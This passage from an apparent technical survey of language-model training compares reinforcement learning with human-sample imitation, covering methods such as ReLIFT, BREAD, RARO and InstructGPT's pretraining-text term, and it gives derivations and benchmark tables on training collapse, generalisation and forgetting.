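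Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a good answer and $z$ the log-odds of that event, or logit, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If good answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, the expected reward is $p$. Reward training follows the gradient of $p$, and teacher forcing follows the gradient of $\log p$:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

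The teacher-forcing gradient is $1/p$ times larger than the reward gradient, where $p$ is the probability that the model generates a good answer. The reward gradient has the extra factor of $p$ because the model must generate a good answer to get any reward, while teacher forcing supplies the answer.

The table follows both gradients with a step size of 1, using the exact expected gradient at each step.

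| Starting $p$ | Groups of eight with no good answer | Steps to reach $p = 0.5$ on reward | Steps to reach $p = 0.5$ on human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 14 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 92% | about 110 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | about 1,000 | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | about 10,000 | 10 |

Each tenfold drop in the success probability $p$ makes recovery through reward take roughly ten times as many steps, but adds only two or three steps to recovery through likelihood training on human samples. GRPO's scaling narrows the gap, because a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65. At $p = 0.01$, the likelihood gradient is about 38 times the average GRPO gradient, compared with 100 times without the scaling. But the GRPO gradient is zero in 92 percent of groups and large in the rest.

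Human samples may be needed only briefly. When $p$ reaches 0.25, 90 percent of groups contain a good answer, so training can continue on the reward alone. HPT follows the same logic, switching to imitation only when all rollouts fail.

The derivation is optimistic in one respect, because $p$ covers all good answers while a human sample is a single text. Much of the sample's gradient raises the probability of that text's particular wording. How much it also raises the probability of other good answers depends on how well the model generalises.

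### Faults that human samples leave in place

The derivation assumes that good answers earn more. Suppose instead that the model has collapsed into an exploit that earns $\Delta$ more than an honest answer. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the human term, the total gradient on the honest answer's logit is

$$(1-p)(\lambda - \Delta p)$$

When $p$ is close to zero, the human term easily outweighs the reward, so $p$ starts to rise again. It stops at $\lambda/\Delta$, the same value it would fall to if the model started out honest. Only a better reward or a larger weight on the human term would change that value.

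Human samples can't correct a mismatch between the sampling and training programs' probabilities either. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.05, the token appears in rollouts twice as often as the training program's probabilities imply. The human sample's gradient doesn't have this error because it uses only the training program's probabilities, but the rollout gradients in the same update still do. Human samples also can't repair parameters that a numerical overflow has filled with invalid values, because the probability computed for a human text is then invalid too.

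A model may also be unable to learn from the text it is given. Zhang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by much stronger models. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 49.4 to 42.6 percent after training on solutions by Google's Gemini, and to 40.8 percent after training on solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

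### ReLIFT: supervised steps on the hardest questions

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, first compared reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning separately. They sorted 1,000 validation questions by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. Reinforcement learning did better on the easy and medium questions, and supervised fine-tuning did better on those the model had never solved, as the derivation predicts. However, supervised fine-tuning also made the model fail some questions it could solve before.

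Their method, ReLIFT, therefore uses imitation only on questions the model fails. The model trains with GRPO on eight rollouts per question. If all eight fail, the program adds the question and a correct solution to a buffer. Once the buffer holds enough questions (64 in the recommended setting), the model takes one teacher-forcing step on a batch from it. Supervised steps are frequent early on and become rarer as the model improves.

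The next table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks and one general benchmark. The last three rows vary the timing of the supervised steps or the questions they use.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 49.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 8,640 solutions, then reinforcement learning | 50.8 |
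| ReLIFT, with 8,640 solutions | 52.6 |
| A supervised step after every eighth reinforcement-learning step | 49.1 |
| ReLIFT's timing, but with questions outside the hardest group | 45.5 |
| A supervised step after every reinforcement-learning step | 23.8 |

The benefit depends on using demonstrations for questions where the reward gives no signal. When used on other questions, they left the model slightly worse than reinforcement learning alone. Adding a supervised step after every reinforcement-learning step made training collapse, and the model ended up scoring lower than it had before training. Ma and colleagues suspect that the two objectives conflict. The collapsed model's answers averaged 6,743 tokens, with a limit of 8,192, so it had apparently learned to match the demonstrations' length but not their accuracy. This run suggests that too many demonstrations can cause the kind of breakdown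 that human samples are often proposed to prevent.

ReLIFT also kept the model's entropy higher than reinforcement learning alone did. Its supervised step includes a small entropy bonus, so this result doesn't show that demonstrations preserve variety on their own.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote every solution. Ma and colleagues say that human experts could write them instead, but they didn't try this because they lacked the resources. A person would probably write much shorter solutions that spell out less of the reasoning, so the gain might not be the same.

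### BREAD: starting partway through a solution

BREAD helps a failing model without training it on an expert solution. It divides the solution into ten parts. If all eight rollouts fail, the model gets the first half as a hint and tries eight more times. BREAD lengthens the hint if all the new attempts fail and shortens it if all succeed. The search stops when some succeed and others fail. GRPO then trains the model on its own continuations, with the hint as part of the prompt.

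The hint helps because it leaves the model fewer steps to get wrong. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and 0.8 percent of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the model is given the first eight steps, it succeeds one time in four, and 90 percent of groups contain a success.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also analyse a toy model that moves at random along a line, one position at a time, and earns a reward for reaching position $K$ within a limited number of moves. The expert gets there in $T$ longer jumps. The toy model can't make such jumps, so it gives the expert's path a probability of zero and can't learn by imitating it. This is an extreme case of a demonstration that is too hard to imitate, but the path is still useful as a hint. Reaching the goal from the start takes on the order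 of $K^2$ moves, while learning one short stretch at a time, working backwards from the end of the expert's path, takes on the order of $K^2/T$ in total. For $K = 100$ and $T = 20$, that is about 500 moves instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

The table shows accuracy on two mathematics datasets for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model and dataset | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | BREAD |
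|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 3 billion, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| 1.5 billion, NuminaMath | 34.7 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion, NuminaMath | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

BREAD beats plain GRPO in every row, though by only 1.4 points in the third. It clearly beats supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO on NuminaMath and roughly matches it on MATH. In the fourth setting, the BREAD paper also tests GRPO with the whole expert solution as one member of each group, much like human-reference injection. This did better than plain GRPO but worse than BREAD.

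The clearest test of a stall used 500 questions that the three-billion-parameter model still couldn't solve in three attempts after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained on 400 of them and tested on the other 100. GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and using the two in sequence brought little or no improvement, while BREAD's accuracy kept rising. Zhang, Huang and colleagues note that the expert solutions can come from people or a larger model, but they don't say which they used for each dataset.

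Both methods restart learning on prompts where a working model gets no reward, but neither paper tests its method on a model that reinforcement learning has already damaged.

### Preventing a collapse

Hao and colleagues come closer to answering this question because they compared several kinds of supervision on a task where plain reinforcement learning collapses. They trained on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a tool-use benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning on other tool-use data before reinforcement learning kept the 1.5-billion-parameter model stable. A newer 1.7-billion-parameter model still collapsed occasionally after the same fine-tuning, although it reached a much higher score first.

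They also added supervision during reinforcement learning. One version replaced some rollouts with the benchmark's solutions and included their rewards in the group's mean and standard deviation. Hao and colleagues found such methods prone to a mismatch between the solutions and what the model writes. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised steps on failed questions, as ReLIFT does, made training much more stable, but the resulting models did worse when the format or content of the task changed.

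Their account of the collapse suggests that a collapsed model could be repaired. They argue that the model can still use tools but that a few control tokens have become too probable and mask this ability, since models trained with GRPO alone still performed fairly well when tested in a different format. If they are right, repair requires correcting only a few token probabilities, and teacher forcing strongly raises the probability of target tokens that have become improbable. The rule for supervised steps would also trigger them automatically after a collapse, because the model would then fail every question. But their experiments add the supervision before or during training, and they don't report adding it to a model that has already collapsed.

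Other work prevents collapse without human-written samples in the update. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models not to give in to a user's claims of authority. In an early run, the answers shrank to under 60 tokens of hedging by step 400, and the rewards within a group became nearly identical. They fixed this with a fairly strong KL penalty and a supervised stage before GRPO, which used answers the model itself had written without such pressure.

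*Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Le Van Kiem, Simsekli and colleagues, September 2026) includes an ablation that isolates a restraint more cleanly. Its diffusion models produce all the tokens of a text in parallel over many passes, and a student model learns to use fewer passes than its 170-million-parameter teacher. In one of the paper's two methods, a discriminator learns to distinguish noised web text from noised student text, and its output sets the reward in a REINFORCE update. A KL term also keeps the student's token probabilities close to the teacher's.

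Without the KL term, the entropy of the student's token frequencies fell to essentially zero, meaning the student wrote one token over and over. In successful runs, the entropy was around 5, equivalent to about 150 equally common tokens. Every positive KL weight tested prevented the collapse, as did a weight that declined during training.

This experiment anchors the student to a frozen teacher model rather than to human text. Web text is used as noised input and as the discriminator's positive examples, but the student never trains to predict it. The result therefore supports having some anchor, but it doesn't show that teacher forcing on human samples would have the same effect.

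### Once the model has degenerated

A direct test would save a model after it collapses, then continue training from that point with and without human samples. No such experiment seems to have been published. The support for the idea that human samples can restore a collapsed model comes from reasoning about the mechanism and from reports from practice. For example, Li and colleagues report that their dialogue generator needed human replies to recover after a few bad batches.

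Verma reports a less successful case, in which a 14-billion-parameter model collapsed while learning to fix bugs in whole software repositories. Training became stable in further runs, but the model still didn't learn, and Verma turned to supervision by a stronger model.

Lowering the learning rate is the easiest of the other remedies. *CPGD* (2025), which studies collapse in models trained with rule-based rewards, says that small learning rates or early stopping can partly reduce collapse but leave the underlying instability. Neither restarts stalled training, because a zero gradient produces no update at any learning rate. Lowering the rate also does not repair a model that has already degenerated.

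Resetting the frozen model means replacing it with a copy of the current one. This removes the KL penalty for changes made so far, so it can help a healthy model whose progress the penalty is limiting. Resetting after a collapse would be a mistake, because the penalty would then keep the model close to its degenerate outputs.

Keeping the old frozen model provides a pull in the right direction, but a weak one. If the frozen model gives good answers with probability $p_0$, the reverse KL penalty pulls the current model's logit back with a force of

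$$\beta\, p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The gradient of the KL penalty contains the same factor of $p$ as the reward gradient. With $p_0 = 0.3$, $p = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, its force is about 0.00008, while a human sample with $\lambda = 0.1$ exerts a force of 0.1, about 1,200 times as much. The swapped KL loss in many GRPO programs has an average force of 0.03, but nearly all of it comes from the one rollout in 10,000 that is good. The human term is clearly the strongest of these for pulling a model out of a collapse.

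Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is more reliable than any of them because it restores the parameters exactly. *M-GRPO* (2025) describes a method of training without external labels that tends to collapse, so someone has to pick the best checkpoint from before the collapse by hand. The paper calls this impractical for continuous training. A rollback also leaves the cause of the breakdown in place, so the resumed run may well break down again.

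It would make most sense to add human samples in that resumed run, from the checkpoint onwards and mainly on prompts where every rollout fails. Repairing the damaged model is worth trying only if no sound checkpoint exists, or if the model learned something valuable between the last sound checkpoint and the collapse.

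## How it differs from imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what an expert did, usually through teacher forcing when the data is text. The mixed update includes a teacher-forcing term, so it is partly imitation learning. The mixed update differs from related methods in where the texts come from, what determines their weight, and whether the model also learns from its own attempts.

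| Method | Texts in the update | Weight on each text | Learns from its own attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Human | 1 | No |
| Reward-weighted imitation (GOLD) | Human | Estimated reward times the model's confidence | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Human first, the model's later | 1 first, the advantage later | In the second stage |
| Mixed update | Human and the model's together | Fixed or reward-based for human texts, the advantage for rollouts | Yes |
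| Inverse reinforcement learning with rollouts | The model's | Advantage under a reward inferred from human texts | Yes |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The model's | Advantage | Yes |

VARL and RCfD are closest to inverse reinforcement learning, because they use demonstrations only to compute the reward.

### Errors that accumulate

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) connects the exposure bias of teacher-forced models to compounding errors, a long-standing problem in robotics. A robot that drifts off the demonstrated path reaches positions that no demonstration covers, so it drifts further.

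Suppose a model makes a mistake at one token in 1,000, and every token after the first mistake is bad. On average, a text of 100 tokens then contains about 5 bad tokens, and a text of 1,000 tokens contains 368, about 75 times as many. If the model recovered within ten tokens of each mistake, the longer text would contain only about 10 bad tokens.

Recovering from mistakes matters more than the error rate. Human-written samples rarely contain the kinds of mistakes the model makes, so they give it little practice at recovering. The model's own rollouts do contain these mistakes, and a rollout that recovers can earn a higher reward than one that doesn't. In the mixed update, the model therefore learns to recover almost entirely from its rollouts.

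### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

The second stage of the standard sequence also trains on rollouts, but the human texts no longer contribute to the gradient. They still influence the starting parameters and, if the developer uses a KL penalty, the frozen model. *SRFT* warns that the model may forget some of what it learned from the demonstrations and get worse for a while.

Such drift occurred in experiments by Limozin and colleagues. After imitating DeepSeek-R1, their Qwen model wrote answers of about 5,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning shortened them to about 3,700. Accuracy also rose, so the change was an improvement for mathematics. If the demonstrations were stories chosen for their style, the same drift could remove the style that the imitation stage was meant to teach. Including a term for human-written samples in the update would keep counteracting this drift.

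On mathematics, however, the corrected sequence beat the mixed methods. ReLIFT scored only 48.8 when Limozin and colleagues reran it on Qwen, although it used more than twice the computation of the sequence with 50 steps of reinforcement learning. After imitation, the model earned the reward on more than 80 percent of its rollouts from the start of reinforcement learning, a level that neither ReLIFT nor LUFFY reached in 500 steps.

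But imitating first isn't always best. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which supervised fine-tuning impaired later reinforcement learning, and other work in which both running the two in sequence and interleaving them could do worse than reinforcement learning alone. It also reports that early checkpoints from the imitation stage make better starting points, and that the highest-scoring checkpoint isn't necessarily the best one to continue from. For stories, where the fully imitation-trained model was very poor, an earlier checkpoint might still have been a useful start.

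### Memorisation and generalisation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument against imitation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model under one rule and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to left and right. The table gives the results under the changed rules, as success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation.

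| Task | Start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that already had some supervised fine-tuning, which it needed to produce answers in a stable format. Their results therefore favour switching to reinforcement learning over continuing to imitate, but they don't show that imitation is unnecessary.

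In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced the collapse and traced much of it to the prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In one test, the prompt gave the moves new names, but the program still accepted only the old ones. The models did almost as well as on the original task, so they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the new instructions. The instructions had never varied in training, so the models could ignore them without doing worse.

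Varying the names and card values during training largely fixed this. Demonstrations with written-out reasoning helped on harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning. But Lin and colleagues took their reasoning demonstrations from a model they had first trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, so their supervised model was imitating solutions that reinforcement learning had already found.

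The same qualification applies to Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one correct solution per question, about 15,000 in all. It did about as well when it used about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had sampled, even though some 98,000 of them were wrong. It did better still when 90 percent of the solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 percent from a larger model.

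Answer format may explain some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1 percent, far below chance. That test also accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning gained.

These results show that imitation learning does not always lead to memorisation, but they give little reason to expect that training on human samples would generalise as well. Supervised fine-tuning generalised well when the training data had many answers to each question, mostly from a model similar to the one being trained. Human datasets usually have one answer per prompt, written in a style very different from the model's.

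Unlike imitation learning, the mixed update also trains the model on answers it generates itself. On the three benchmarks outside mathematics used by Limozin and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 52.4, while every mixed method and the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored at least 56.2. Learning from its own attempts seems to help the model generalise, whether during imitation or after it.

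### The reward implied by teacher forcing

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from expert behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. But many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, if every text earns zero reward, whatever people wrote is optimal.

Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, assume that people choose each token with probability proportional to $e^{q}$, where $q$ is the total reward still to come after that choice. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities in the same way, so its score $f$ can serve as $q$. The next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the likelihood of the human texts under this assumption is the product of the next-token probabilities, and maximising it is teacher forcing.

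The reward for adding token $a$ to the text $s$ is then its score minus the best score available afterwards:

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \max_{a'} f(s + a,\, a')$$

If "sat" has a score of 5 and the best token after it has a score of 4.2, choosing "sat" earns 0.8. Over a whole text, most of the terms cancel:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \max_a f(s_1,a) - \sum_t \left[\max_a \log \pi(a \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

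The first term depends only on the prompt. The second lowers the reward whenever the text departs from the most probable token, so a text that always uses the most probable token scores highest. This reward adds no information to what the teacher-forced model already has, and a policy that fully maximised it would write one predictable text per prompt.

It is useful in practice for prompts that have no human answer. Hao, Liu and Mou trained a model on 60,000 dialogue pairs, derived a reward from that model, and used the reward for reinforcement learning on a million further prompts. BLEU, measured on sequences of up to two words, rose from 8.96 to 11.02, while training on the model's own answers as if they were human gave 9.10. On paraphrasing, a related score rose by only half a point.

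Errors in the reward provably stay proportional to the largest error in the raw scores. But that maximum is taken over all possible texts, including garbled ones the model never trained on. A policy trained on the reward could start producing such texts, and the proof does not guarantee that the errors there are small.

Wulfmeier and colleagues use a similar reward as a regulariser. For each token of a human text they minimise

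$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \left( v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s') \right)^2$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding the token, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $v$ is a smooth version of the maximum score, $\log \sum_a e^{f(s,a)}$. Since $v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) = f(s,a)$, the bracketed term is the reward of Hao, Liu and Mou with the smooth maximum instead of the exact one. The method is teacher forcing plus a penalty on large implied rewards, and $\lambda = 0$ gives plain teacher forcing. It needs no rollouts, so despite its name it is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to the mixed update.

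On arithmetic problems and summaries, this brought small gains in performance over teacher forcing and larger gains in variety. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried GAIL, an older method in which a discriminator rewards rollouts that resemble the demonstrations. To keep it stable, they started from a teacher-forced model and added further loss terms, including the likelihood of the human texts. This makes their version of GAIL a mixed update, with much the same remedy as the 2017 dialogue system. Even with these changes, GAIL was very hard to stabilise on Google's PaLM 2.

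### RARO: learning from a comparison with the expert

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents a more recent adversarial method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), for training a model to reason when the demonstrations contain only final answers. Teacher forcing doesn't suit this case well, because the likelihood of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could precede it.

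In RARO, the model first acts as a writer, producing reasoning and an answer. The same model then acts as a critic, which sees the expert's answer and the writer's answer without labels, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, and the writer gets 1 if the critic picks the writer's answer. On mathematics, a tie gives the critic 0.55 and the writer 0.6. The critic therefore does best by declaring a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55 percent, which keeps random guesses from adding noise to the writer's reward. GRPO trains both roles, and the expert's answer affects the update only through these rewards.

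Cai and colleagues tested three tasks with different kinds of demonstration. For Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, the demonstrations were solutions by GPT-5. For DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, they were the correct final answers. For poetry, they were about 40,000 published poems by people, and GPT-5 wrote the prompts and judged the results.

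A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 percent on Countdown with RARO, 40.7 percent with supervised fine-tuning, and 57.7 percent with reinforcement learning using a checker. The next table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on the other tasks.

| Training | DeepMath accuracy | Poetry score, 0–100 | Wins against the human poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.3 | 65.4 | 5.9% |
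| Reward from the likelihood of the expert's answer | 49.3 | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 57.5 | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 66.2 | – | – |

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is a little unfair because the fine-tuned model was trained to answer without reasoning first. DeepMath also suits the method unusually well. A correct answer matches the expert's, so the critic can approximate a checker by calling a tie when the two answers match. Two poems never match in this way, so the poetry result is more relevant to human writing, though it depends on GPT-5's judgments and covers only 256 test poems.

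Training needed several measures to stay stable. Half of the critic's comparisons use the model's earlier answers, stored in a replay buffer, because the writer could otherwise cycle through old exploits that the critic no longer detected. Removing the buffer lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3 to 35.4 percent. Accuracy was 35.9 percent without the critic's reasoning, 36.9 when the critic judged answers singly, and 38.6 without ties. Using separate models for the two roles gave 39.4 percent, a difference from 41.3 small enough to be chance. Even with these measures, rewards oscillated on poetry. Training on Countdown also took more steps than with a checker, because the critic had to learn its role first.

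Cai and colleagues didn't compare RARO with a mixed update. The natural baseline would have been teacher forcing on human poems combined with rollouts scored by a judge.

### A case on the boundary

The update is pure imitation when every rollout earns the same reward, the human text has a constant weight, and there is no KL penalty, because only the teacher-forcing term changes the parameters. If the human text has zero weight, the update is ordinary reinforcement learning.

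The same training run can move between imitation and reinforcement learning from one prompt to the next. With a pass-or-fail checker, all samples in most groups get the same reward when the model rarely succeeds, but at a success rate of 50 percent this happens in fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight. A method that gives human samples a constant weight can therefore start as almost pure imitation and become mostly reinforcement learning without any change of settings.

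The human text needs a constant weight because a weight based on reward would be zero whenever the text received the same reward as the rollouts. The rollouts' weights would be zero too, so the model would learn nothing.

### Is human quality a ceiling?

Even pure imitation can beat the average author. Suppose 60 percent of people solve a problem and the rest give scattered wrong answers. A perfect imitator that samples from the full distribution of human answers is right 60 percent of the time, so on average it does no better than the people it imitates. A perfect imitator that always outputs the most probable answer is right every time. The argument that a model cannot surpass the human texts it learns from assumes, among other things, that a good imitator is no better than the people it imitates, so it does not apply to the second case.

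The argument also assumes that nothing in training pushes the model past the human texts, but in the mixed update the reward can. In the earlier case with two answers and raw rewards, a human weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ didn't stop the model from mostly writing the other answer, whose reward was higher by 1. If the difference were 0.1 or less, the model would keep writing the human answer even if the other one was better. A fixed human weight therefore blocks small improvements but only slows large ones. A reward-based weight with negative values set to zero stops holding the model back once its rollouts outscore the human text.

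The reward can train the model to write better than the human samples only if the scorer can score better writing above the human text. ROUGE can't do this, and a judge model may score another text higher because of a flaw in the judge.

The model must also find the better answers. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, analyse training in which a guide writes the opening of a text and the model continues it. Under certain conditions, the model's expected reward $V^{\pi}$ comes close to the best possible value $V^*$:

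$$V^{\pi} \geq V^{*} - O\!\left(H^2 \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d^g(s)}\, \epsilon\right)$$

$H$ is the maximum length and $\epsilon$ is the improvement still available from changing one token at a time. The fraction compares how often the best policy and the guide produce each partial text $s$. The guide's quality doesn't appear in the bound, so a mediocre guide can work if it sometimes produces the openings of the best texts. If it never produces one of them, the fraction is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Openings of human texts could serve as the guide, much as BREAD uses the first part of an expert solution.

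In their experiments, a GPT-2 model trained with GPT-3 as its guide outscored GPT-3 at continuing film reviews positively. This is modest evidence, since GPT-3 had no training for the task and the guide wasn't human.

A ceiling at human quality is more plausible for methods that reward resemblance to human texts. RCfD rewards matching the human score. RARO rewards its critic for identifying the expert's answer, so if the model's poems became recognisably better than human ones, a good critic would learn to use that difference to pick out the human poem, and the model would be penalised for writing better. RARO's poems are still well short of that point, since its best model won a quarter of the comparisons and poems as good as the human ones would win about half.

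## How it differs from replay

Replay means storing texts and training on them again in later updates. A developer can store general training text, the model's own past answers, or demonstrations. Training on human samples resembles replay because it also uses texts that the current version of the model didn't write. Human samples differ from general text because they answer the training prompts, and from the model's past answers because people wrote the samples.

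### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

Developers first train a language model to predict a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. This stage is called pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, replayed some of that text while training InstructGPT by reinforcement learning. Their method, PPO-ptx, maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{frozen}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

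where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text. The reward comes from a model of labelers' preferences, and the frozen model comes from supervised fine-tuning. They set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, though $\gamma$ also depends on how the program scales the two losses, so it doesn't mean that a passage counts 28 times as much as a rollout. Each rollout came with eight pretraining passages, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training.

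They added the term because reinforcement learning on customers' prompts had damaged unrelated abilities. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when each prompt includes a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, before fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The same, plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
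| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The recovery was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and pretraining text brought it back only to 15.2.

A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting the pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ to 20 or more restored performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ a hundredfold, to 2.0, did not restore it and sharply lowered the reward. The penalty probably failed because it compares the trained model with the reference model only on answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

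Pretraining text also made training more stable. Without it, every run on the two smaller models with a learning rate above about $8 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged. Runs that included the text were less sensitive to the learning rate. Text can therefore help prevent a breakdown even if it contains no answers to the training prompts.

For the same reason, the pretraining term does little for the quality of the answers. It contains no training prompt, so it affects the answers only through the parameters that all texts share. Suppose a model could adjust its answers to each prompt separately and, as in the earlier example, an exploit earns 1 and an honest output earns 0.5. A human term with a weight of 0.1 would keep the honest output's probability at 20 percent, while a pretraining term of any weight would let it fall to zero, because the pretraining text contains neither output. In the InstructGPT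 experiments, adding pretraining text hardly changed labelers' preferences.

The web text may even bring back faults that the reward had removed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one version of the prompt told the model to decline to answer unless it was certain. With that prompt, the largest model gave truthful responses 94 percent of the time when fine-tuned without pretraining text and 61 percent with it, compared with 44 percent for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but pretraining text contains many of those misconceptions.

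### Does reinforcement learning still need it?

More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than the InstructGPT results imply. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, then compared models that did equally well on the new task. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed almost unchanged after GRPO, even though it used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

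Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. This divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 percent in the language models. Changes in the parameters or internal activations predicted forgetting less well.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples, based on an ablation that compared four methods. The two methods that used such samples caused little forgetting, whether or not they also lowered the probability of wrong answers, and the other two caused more. This contradicts the explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025), who credited the negative examples. Lambert also cites *Retaining by Doing* (2025), whose subtitle attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data.

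Two policies can solve a task equally well but differ in how far they move from the original model. Suppose the original model writes a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, correct answer A 30 percent and correct answer B 10 percent. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling gives A 75 percent and B 25 percent. The resulting policy has a divergence from the original model of 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. If every human sample shows B, full imitation leads to a policy that always writes B, which is also always right but has a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradients reach the perfect policy closest to the original model.

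These results weaken the case for adding a pretraining term when all the training texts are rollouts. Lambert counts this term as part of the "scaffolding" that developers add to stabilise one setup and often drop in the next generation of models.

The InstructGPT scores only partly fit this account. At 1.3 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning had already lowered SQuADv2 from 58.9 to 46.6, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 48.1, so imitation seems to have caused the loss. At 175 billion, the supervised model still scored 65.9 and the reinforcement-learning model 52.0. The comparison is rough because reinforcement learning started from a slightly different supervised model, but that stage seems to have caused most of the loss at that size. The failure of the hundredfold KL penalty is also hard to reconcile with the idea that drift on the training prompts determines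 forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used much smaller models and narrower tasks, and they note that the relationship is untested at the largest scales.

They also didn't study methods that add outside texts to rollouts, as the mixed update does. If human samples weaken the effect, a developer who adds them has more reason to include pretraining text. Measuring the divergence on the training prompts would be an easy way to check whether they do.

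### Three ways to reuse past answers

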